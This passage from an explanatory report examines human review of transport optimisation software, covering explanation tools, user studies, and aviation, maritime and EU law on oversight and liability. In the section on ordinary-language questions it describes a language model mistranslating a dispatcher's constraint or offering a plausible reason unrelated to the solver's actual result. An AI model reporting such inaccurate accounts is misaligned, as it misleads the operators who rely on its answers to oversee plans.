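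The 12 km figure is also less precise than it looks. Suppose the solver stops once it has proved that a plan is within 1% of the best possible score. The best original plan could be as short as 475.2 km, and the best plan using van 2 as short as 487.1 km. Her choice could therefore add anywhere from about 7 to 17 km. If the solver stops at 3%, using van 2 might add no distance.

A second run may also rearrange thirty routes unrelated to the garden centre. The system can keep those routes fixed, which makes the comparison easier to read but may make her choice look more expensive than it is.

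People can work out explanations themselves, but not quickly. *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (2022) tested ten people who had used a workforce scheduling tool at the bank J.P. Morgan. They took an average of 196 seconds to work out an explanation in one scenario and 186 in another, while the researchers' program took less than a second in each. At those speeds, a German train dispatcher with two minutes to judge a recommendation would have time only for the program's answer. These times do not show whose explanations were more useful.

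### When a request is impossible

When the solver can't satisfy a request, a list of a few conditions that can't all be met together is more useful than "No solution found". That message alone doesn't help the dispatcher decide whether to ring a customer, borrow a bigger van or give up.

For example, the bakery's dispatcher might want one van to call at both A and B, which are only four minutes apart. The system has five conditions to consider:

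1. One van calls at both A and B.
2. Only one van calls at each café.
3. No van carries more than ten crates.
4. Both vans go out.
5. No driver works more than four hours.

The system removes one condition and runs the solver again. If there is still no solution, that condition did not cause the problem, so the system leaves it out. If a solution appears, the system puts the condition back. It then tests the next one.

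Here it keeps the first three conditions and discards the last two. A and B have ordered eleven crates between them, so a single van can't deliver both orders in full. The dispatcher can give up her request, find a larger van or let two vans call at the same café, but asking a driver to work longer won't help.

Under the third option, one van could take five crates to A and five to B, while the other dropped off A's last crate on its way to C and D. The two rounds would take 26 and 44 minutes, a total of 70, six minutes less than the "optimal" plan. Café A would have to accept two deliveries, and the dispatcher can phone to ask whether it will.

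This method finds a minimal set of conditions, meaning that removing any one of them would resolve the conflict within the set. The model may contain a smaller conflict, but finding the smallest takes more computing. Even the simple method needs one run per condition. With 200 conditions and ten seconds a run, that is about 33 minutes, so the system may need to remove conditions in groups. After the dispatcher chooses a repair, the system should check the whole plan again in case a second conflict remains.

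*Trustworthy and Explainable Decision-Making for Workforce allocation* (Strahl, Hall and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype from Airbus and KU Leuven that assigns teams to scheduled tasks. When no allocation is possible, the prototype explains why and lets people resolve the conflict interactively. The developers intended to evaluate it in a real industrial setting, but the paper presents no results from users.

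### Explained schedules at Terranova

In *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation*, Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025) tested their explanations on 28 people who know the industry, all employees of Terranova, which supplies software to utilities. The participants had to repair schedules for workers who travel between jobs, as a coordinator must when someone calls in sick.

The tool treats each assignment, such as "worker 1 does job C", as an argument that can conflict with others. Assigning the same job to two workers creates a conflict, as does assigning a worker a job that requires a skill they lack. The tool also checks whether the worker with the heaviest load would have less to do if they passed a job to somebody else or swapped one. It uses these checks to show the coordinator whether a change is good and why.

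Each employee answered half the questions by hand and half with the tool, in one of four randomly assigned orders. Leigh and colleagues found that 74% of answers were correct with the tool and 54% by hand. The median time per question was 71 seconds with the tool and 368 seconds by hand.

This is a large improvement, but the explanations may not account for all of it. The tool also calculated distances, drew charts and suggested changes, so some of the benefit probably came from having a computer do the arithmetic. The 608 answers came from only 28 people, which makes the result less certain than the paper's statistical test implies. Leigh and colleagues also left out unanswered questions, and only half the employees in one group finished.

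Another problem is that the researchers counted a schedule as correct if it passed the tool's own checks, and the tool was not always right. In one sample question, worker 1 visits job B at map position (5, 5), while worker 2 visits C at (0, 7), D at (3, 2) and A at (6, 2). The paper gives moving C to worker 1 as a correct answer. This move shortens the longest round from 22.2 to 19.5, measured in straight lines from a depot at (0, 0). Moving A instead would shorten it to 16.6, so the published answer is not the best one if only distance counts.

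On another question, the tool recommended a schedule that Leigh and colleagues acknowledge was suboptimal. Every respondent gave a completion time that was optimal by the tool's standards. An employee who used the tool to check the recommendation would have found no reason to object.

Employees did worst on a question about shared equipment, where only 29% gave a correct schedule. A job needed two instruments that the initial schedule had given to different workers. Moving the job to either worker left one instrument with the other, so the tool looped between the two options. The solution was to reassign an instrument. Naming the broken rule was not enough, and suggesting a repair would probably have helped.

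### One recommendation, several alternatives or criticism

Software can show an operator one recommendation, several good alternatives or criticism of the operator's own plan. A single recommendation is the quickest to read and helped pilots in ordinary cases, but seeing a poor route early seems to have influenced how they judged the alternatives.

Alternative plans can reveal a trade-off hidden in the optimiser's output. If the bakery's dispatcher sees both workable plans, she can decide whether room for another crate in each van is worth five extra minutes. The software can find alternatives by searching for the plan that differs most from the best one, within a limit on extra time. A tight limit can exclude useful alternatives. At 5%, the bakery's software could consider only plans of up to 79.8 minutes, so the dispatcher would never see the 81-minute plan.

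More plans also take more effort to compare. In one Terranova question, employees had to choose the best of three schedules, and those with the tool did no better than those without it. Leigh and colleagues suggest that downloading and comparing several schedules caused confusion, although the answer was fairly easy to see from the routes. A dispatcher would probably do better with two or three plans shown together on one map, with only the differences marked.

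Software can instead criticise a plan that the operator has already proposed, pointing out broken rules and cheaper exchanges. Operators then have to form their own view before they see the software's suggestions, so those suggestions can't shape their first thoughts. The Terranova tool and the editable routes in Liu and colleagues' experiment both work partly in this way, although their users started from an existing plan.

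Drafting plans takes time that many operators don't have. If each of forty routes took as long as a Terranova question did by hand, a dispatcher would need just over four hours. A depot could have dispatchers draft plans only for the few routes where a mistake would be most serious, and show them a finished recommendation for the rest.

A critic that uses the optimiser's model misses whatever that model leaves out. On the flight over Texas, such a critic would have flagged a pilot's wide detour around the storms as a waste of fuel.

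### Asking in ordinary language

A language model can save the dispatcher from writing constraints. She types "What if van 3 made no more than 12 stops?", the model translates this for the solver, and a few seconds later she reads a one-sentence answer.

But the translation may use "exactly" in place of "at most", an error that *AlphaOPT* found to be common. Suppose the current plan covers 480 km. With at most 12 stops for van 3, the best plan gives it nine stops and covers 486 km. With exactly 12, the best plan covers 498 km. The dispatcher reads that her idea would add 18 km, when it would add six, and drops it. She has no reason to suspect the figure, because the reply is fluent and the figure did come from the solver.

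Showing her the translated constraint would help in this case, because she would probably notice the word "exactly". It would help less when something is missing, like the school that the agent in *Let's Have a Conversation* left out. There, a short list of changes, including "one school has no assignment", would have given the decision-maker a better chance of catching the mistake.

A language model can also give a plausible reason unrelated to the solver's result. The stated reason might be that van 2 is too far from the garden centre, when the real obstacle is the driver's hours. The dispatcher would then check the map instead of the unloading time and miss the error she could have corrected. To prevent this, the software can take the distances and broken rules straight from the solver and use the language model only to put them into sentences.

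In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, a falling line gave people little information about a solver's quality but made them trust a poor one. A persuasive, confidently worded paragraph from a language model could have the same effect, although the experiment did not test this.

### What to put in front of the reviewer

The evidence supports giving a reviewer the following:

- **The plan in its familiar form**, such as each van's stops and times. Cegarra and Hoc found that schedulers needed this to perform well and avoid complacency.
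- **The effects on people**, such as the longest rides and working days, which Louisville's planners never received.
- **The assumptions behind the plan**, especially forecasts and loading times. Pilots who chose the eastern route over Texas overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast.
- **A way to change the plan and see the result at once**, including any rules the change would break. Liu and colleagues found that people who could edit routes were better at telling a good solver from a mediocre one.
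- **The conflicting conditions and a possible repair** when a request is impossible. Most Terranova employees failed the equipment question, where moving the job could not fix the conflict.
- **The constraint the software added and a list of what changed**, whenever a language model has translated the reviewer's question. The list would expose omissions such as the missing school in *Let's Have a Conversation*.

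## What does the law require, and who answers for an unchecked plan?

The law lets a few operators veto a plan before it takes effect and gives many affected people a review, usually afterwards. A US airline captain who thinks a flight is unsafe can refuse to sign for it, and the flight does not leave. Under new EU rules, a courier can ask why an app stopped offering her work, but the company has two weeks to reply. The bakery's dispatcher can stop a van only because her employer lets her.

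### Two signatures for an American flight

A scheduled US airline flight needs a release, the document that authorises it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for dispatch release* (1996), the captain and a dispatcher sign the release only if both believe the flight can be made safely. The rule applies however the airline chose the route, so an optimiser's route also needs both signatures.

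The dispatcher and the captain can still veto the plan after take-off. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for operational control* (2014) requires the dispatcher to monitor the flight, and to cancel or replan it if either of them thinks it can't continue safely. On charter flights, the captain shares responsibility with the airline's director of operations, who may delegate the work but not the responsibility. A director who let software plan the flights would therefore still answer for them.

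The Federal Aviation Administration's *Part 121 Air Carrier Operational Control* (2010), a guide for airlines and inspectors, explains that joint responsibility is meant to reduce errors. Both people must agree to any change that requires amending the release. The airline must also be able to get a message between the aircraft and the dispatch office within four minutes.

The guide cites a fatal accident in January 2000. Investigators recommended that the FAA tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight to keep to the schedule. According to the guide, business objectives must not override the safety concerns of the captain or dispatcher.

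A captain and a dispatcher who both sign a plan may not have judged it independently. If they start from the same recommended route and forecast, they may miss the same danger.

The veto is also limited to stopping unsafe flights and can't make the airline operate a safe one. According to the guide, managers may cancel flights in advance, for lack of crew or aircraft, without asking the dispatcher.

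### A ship's master and the charterer's route

The SOLAS convention, the main international treaty on ship safety, forbids the owner, the charterer, the operating company or anyone else from blocking or limiting a decision that the master, as a professional, considers necessary to keep people safe at sea and protect the marine environment (shipinspection.eu, *SOLAS regulation V/34. 1 makes it illegal for a person to compromise*). The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency confirms in *MGN 610 (M+F) Amendment 1 navigation* (2025) that the rule applies to all vessels.

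However, a master who rejects a recommended route may cost the shipowner money, as happened in the Hill Harmony case. The ship was on time charter, which means a company had hired it with its crew and decided where it went. According to the UK P&I Club's *Hill Harmony*, the charterers took advice from a weather-routing service and ordered the ship to sail from Vancouver to Japan by the northern route. The master had met heavy weather on a similar voyage some months before, so he went south, and he did the same on a second voyage. *Rhumb Line or Great Circle?*, a commentary on an early judgment in the case, puts the delay on the first voyage at about 7.7 days.

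The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against the shipowners in December 2000. According to the case summary *Whistler International Ltd v Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha Ltd (The Hill Harmony)*, the shorter route was safe, and the master's own view of its safety was not decisive. The insurer Steamship Mutual concludes that a master must follow the charterer's route unless there are overriding circumstances, but must refuse a dangerous order in extreme situations.

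SOLAS forbids anyone to stop the master from acting for safety. The ruling concerns the charter contract, which determines who pays for a detour that turns out to be unjustified. At a hire rate of $10,000 a day, for example, 7.7 days would cost $77,000 before fuel. A master who wants to reject a recommended route should therefore record evidence about the present voyage, such as a worsening forecast or damage to the ship, because a bad experience on the last voyage may not be enough.

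Commercial pressure can also weaken the veto. CHIRP, a charity that collects confidential safety reports, published a complaint about charter contracts that require ships to berth on one side whatever the wind and tide. According to the complaint, masters who failed to comply could be removed from the ship. One report can't show how common this is, but the International Group of P&I Clubs, an association of ship insurers, also acknowledges that some masters may hesitate to use their authority for fear of repercussions.

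### What the Platform Work Directive gives drivers and couriers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that use automated systems to organise people's work through an app or website, the best-known being ride-hailing and food delivery companies. It applies to software that makes or supports decisions about workers, explicitly including decisions about their access to work assignments. An optimiser that matches couriers to deliveries is therefore covered even if a dispatcher approves each match.

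Some of the directive's protections apply to every job the software assigns. Others apply only to more serious decisions.

| Protection | Assigning jobs | Refusing payment | Suspending or closing an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the main factors and their relative importance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oversight by staff who can override the software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An explanation, and a person to discuss it with | Yes | Yes | Yes |
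| A written reply within two weeks to a request for review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Written reasons by the day the decision takes effect | Not usually | Yes | Yes |
| A person must take the decision | Not usually | Not usually | Yes |

The qualifier "not usually" is needed because the last two protections also cover decisions with similarly serious effects. If the software offers a courier only three jobs on a quiet Monday because other couriers are closer to the restaurants, that is ordinary allocation, and the company can leave it to the software. But if the software bars her from all jobs for a week because she declined five, it has restricted her account, and a person must make that decision.

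A courier whose ranking drops, so that she gets four offers a day instead of twenty, falls between these cases. Nobody has formally barred her, but the directive's preamble describes restricting an account as any limit on a person's ability to work through it, including limits on access to assignments. She could argue that a person should have made the decision. The company could reply that she was only ranked lower on each job, and courts will have to decide whether that counts as a restriction.

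The courier can also ask why she got no job at all, because the preamble extends the right to an explanation to "the lack of a decision". But an answer in two weeks comes too late for her to do a half-hour delivery she missed. If a wrong address in the data makes her miss four jobs a day, she could miss 40 over the ten working days before the company has to reply. The reply is still useful if it leads the company to correct the address.

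The deadline for correcting a decision can also pass before the company has to answer a request to review it. When a decision infringes someone's rights, the company must correct it within two weeks of making it, or offer compensation if it can't. If a company wrongly refuses a payment on 1 March and the driver asks for a review on 10 March, the correction is due by 15 March, but the company has until 24 March to answer the request.

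A company must describe an optimiser to workers' representatives before using it, and consult them about introducing or substantially changing it. The representatives may bring in an expert if they need one, and the company must pay for the expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country. The consultation lets them challenge the optimiser's objective before it assigns any jobs, but not the individual plans it produces later.

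The company must also evaluate the effects of the system's decisions at least every two years. The staff who oversee those decisions must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and the company may not dismiss or discipline staff for doing so.

The bakery probably falls outside these rules. The preamble contrasts platforms with traditional transport dispatch, which suggests that a firm planning rounds for its own drivers is not meant to be covered. But Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) warns that many companies outside the gig economy may be covered if they provide services through an app or website and use automated systems to organise the work. A parcel company that takes orders online and tracks its drivers could be one of them. Self-employed drivers also have the right to an explanation and review, unless they count as business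 users under a separate EU regulation.

### Four countries met the deadline

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which cites a survey by EUobserver. A few days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) had counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, so Lithuania seems to have finished just before the deadline.

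The news site 444 reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, and that about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. According to Human Rights Watch, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft law by late November. The European Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for delays with a different directive.

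The delay matters to drivers because a directive binds governments, and a private company generally has to follow it only once it is written into national law. A courier in Berlin can't yet use the directive alone to demand the two-week reply from a delivery app.

### When an optimiser is high-risk under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a regulation that binds companies directly, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

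The requirement to be aware of automation bias is modest. A pilot could know about the bias and still miss the weakness in the forecast over Texas, because he had examined the recommendation and thought his reasons were good. Neither article sets a minimum share of bad plans that overseers must catch.

An amending law postponed these duties when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

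Two entries on the list matter most for transport. One covers AI used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic. The other covers AI that allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour, personal traits or characteristics. The table applies these entries to some typical optimisers. No court has yet ruled on such cases, so the table's answers are probable readings of the text.

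| AI system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sets speed limits or closes lanes to prevent collisions | Probably | It protects people's safety in road traffic |
| Gives the best delivery jobs to couriers who rarely decline | Probably | It allocates work by behaviour |
| Plans parcel routes from addresses, time windows and van sizes | Probably not | It uses nothing about the drivers and does not control traffic |
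| Plans the same routes but gives slower drivers fewer stops | Probably | It now uses each driver's performance |
| Recommends which train goes first | Probably not through these entries | The traffic entry names roads, not railways |

The second parcel router may use the same solver as the first. A planner could therefore bring the software within the high-risk rules just by adding each driver's average time per stop to the input data. A firm should repeat the test whenever it changes the data, as well as when it buys the software.

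The Act exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as narrow procedural tasks, but not systems that profile individuals. It mostly leaves the detailed requirements for safety equipment in trains and aircraft to separate transport laws.

It is also unclear whether a conventional solver counts as AI. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude some systems based on established mathematical optimisation methods. AlphaRoute told Louisville's school board that it used algorithms and mathematical modelling, not AI. A vendor in Europe might use the same argument to stay outside the AI Act. That argument would not help a delivery platform avoid the Platform Work Directive, which applies to automated systems of any kind.

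Article 14 of the EU AI Act probably doesn't apply to software that plans parcel routes, even though a brittle set of routes can exhaust forty drivers or put a lorry under a low bridge. Road safety, working-time, and health and safety laws still apply. They can make the firm answer for a dangerous plan, but they don't generally require anyone to review the optimiser's output line by line before loading.

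### The Amsterdam rulings on symbolic review

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies throughout the EU, to both employees and self-employed people. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract. Even then, as the European Union's directive summarises the rule, the person can at least obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

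Companies could try to use the word "solely" to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve". The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this in April 2023, in cases drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and said its staff had reviewed the decisions. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had failed to show that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic.

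In these rulings, the court also treated the automatic assignment of rides as a decision that significantly affects drivers, because it influences what they earn, and held that drivers were entitled to information about how it worked. Article 22 can therefore apply to everyday allocation as well as to dismissals.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. By the same reasoning, a program's ranking of drivers might itself be an automated decision, even if a dispatcher formally assigns each job.

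To show that a dispatcher's involvement is real, a company would need evidence that she could change the assignment, understood it and considered it. If she approves 400 matches an hour, she has nine seconds for each, including the time to read the names. If she also never changes one, her log would look much like the symbolic review in the Uber case. A low override rate doesn't prove that review is a formality, since the matches may be good, but nine seconds would be hard to defend for a decision that could cost someone a day's pay.

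Article 22 applies only to decisions about people. A plan that sends van 2 to café D is mainly a decision about a van, whereas a roster that gives a named driver a month of night shifts could well be covered.

### What regulators say companies get wrong

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, sets out 12 flawed assumptions about oversight in the European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). One is the assumption behind the "approve" button, that no automated decision-making takes place if a person supervises the system. Companies also wrongly assume that:

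- automation does not influence people's judgement;
- a system hands control to a person when a case is unusual;
- operators have the authority to decide and a suitable way to override the system;
- people and machines work better together;
- explanations improve oversight;
- operators know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions.

These assumptions can be false, but they aren't always. Explanations made people trust a poor routing solver in one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, but explanations that came with a way to repair the schedule helped Terranova's employees. The assumption about unusual cases is especially risky with dispatch agents that choose which exceptions to show to a person.

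The EDPS paper gives no legal interpretation, so a company that ignores it has not necessarily broken the law. It covers automated systems whether or not they use AI. Its remedies include enough time for each review, regular audits, checks on samples of decisions and feedback from the people affected. It also recommends that organisations treat oversight as an important safeguard, not as a way to hold the reviewer responsible when the system fails.

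### Reviewers who take the blame

That last recommendation answers an objection to human review. A reviewer with little control can make a system look safe and then take the blame when it fails. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology, in the words the EDPS quotes, "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

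In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. He argued that requiring oversight therefore makes faulty software appear legitimate and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

The same could happen at a parcel depot. Suppose a dispatcher has ten minutes to approve forty routes, or 15 seconds each, and one lorry then hits a low bridge that was missing from the data. The log would show her approval, but not that a manager had set the ten-minute limit or that nobody had given her a list of bridges.

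Defenders of review can answer that this is an argument against token review, and that the law can demand something better. American captains and dispatchers carry responsibility, but they also have the power to refuse. The Platform Work Directive requires companies to provide enough staff and protects those staff from dismissal. Article 14 of the AI Act gives overseers no comparable protection. Legal protection may still not be enough, since some ships' masters hesitate to use their veto even though it is one of the strongest in transport.

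Another reply is that even weak review stops some bad plans. Six of the ten pilots rejected the poor route over Texas, which would have gone through every time without their review. This does not refute Green's argument that an organisation should not use a reviewer to justify software that would be unacceptable without one. He wants agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the task and that there is evidence for the proposed form of oversight.

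Green was writing about governments, and no public body approves a parcel company's routing software. But the company can still gather evidence on whether its review works, for instance by planting faults in draft plans and counting how many its dispatchers catch. If dispatchers catch few faults when they have 15 seconds per route, the company knows before any accident that its review doesn't work. If an accident follows, the managers who kept that review process are mainly responsible.

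### Who pays

The firm running the service usually pays for a failed plan, whoever reviewed it. The Department of Transportation penalised Southwest, not its schedulers, for the 2022 disruption. In the Hill Harmony case, the shipowners bore the cost of the master's choice. In most countries, employers must also compensate people injured by their employees' carelessness at work.

Even when the law makes the company pay, the company can still blame the dispatcher who reviewed the plan, and the dispatcher can lose a job, a promotion or a professional licence.

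Vendors may have to pay compensation more often under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation from a manufacturer when a defective product injures them or damages their property. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a shop's lost sales when a van comes late. Claims for those losses still depend on the contract, so a firm buying an optimiser should settle in writing who checks the data and who confirms that a correction has been made. Louisville's school district never received such a confirmation from AlphaRoute.

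### Records that show who knew and who could act

After a failure, people tend to remember giving clearer warnings than they did and having less power than they had. Records made at the time can correct these memories if they cover more than the final approval.

| What an investigator needs to know | Record to keep | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw | A copy of the plan, its inputs and any flags, as they appeared on the screen | Whether café D's opening hours were there |
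| How long she had | When the plan arrived, when she opened it and the commit point | Louisville's coordinators got the final routes a week before publication |
| Who could stop the plan | The name of the person with that authority, and any handover | Louisville's coordinators could change routes but not postpone them |
| Who raised a concern, and who answered | Each challenge, the reply and the time of both | Louisville's list of more than 70 schools with late buses |
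| Why someone overrode the plan | The reason and the evidence available then | The Hill Harmony master's reasons for going south |

Existing rules require only part of this. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disposition of load manifest, dispatch release, and flight plans* (2010) requires US airlines to keep the dispatch release and flight plan for at least three months. These documents show who accepted which route, but not which other routes that person considered or what concerns they had. The AI Act will require firms using high-risk AI systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months.

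Both periods are too short for some purposes. A platform company that evaluates its system every two years can't examine decisions from the first year if it deleted the logs after six months. It may also need the logs in court. The Platform Work Directive allows judges to order a company to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information, but an order can't recover records the company never made.

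Suppose the bakery's van reaches café D at half past seven and finds the door locked. If the log reads "approved, 6:04", the owner learns only that the dispatcher clicked a button. A better log records that the plan arrived at 6:00, that she opened it at 6:02, that the opening hours were missing from the screen, and that she had asked the planner on Monday to add them and received no answer. The owner would probably blame the dispatcher if he had only the first log, but with the second he would ask the planner why nobody had replied.

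Detailed logs also let managers watch the reviewers. A dispatcher who knows that her employer times every click may approve plans faster, or leave each one open for a minute without reading it. The firm can reduce this risk by telling dispatchers what it records, letting them see and correct their own entries, and using the log to check the workload before examining any individual's conduct. If a dispatcher approved forty routes in two minutes, an average of three seconds each, the firm should first question the manager who decided how many dispatchers to put on the shift.
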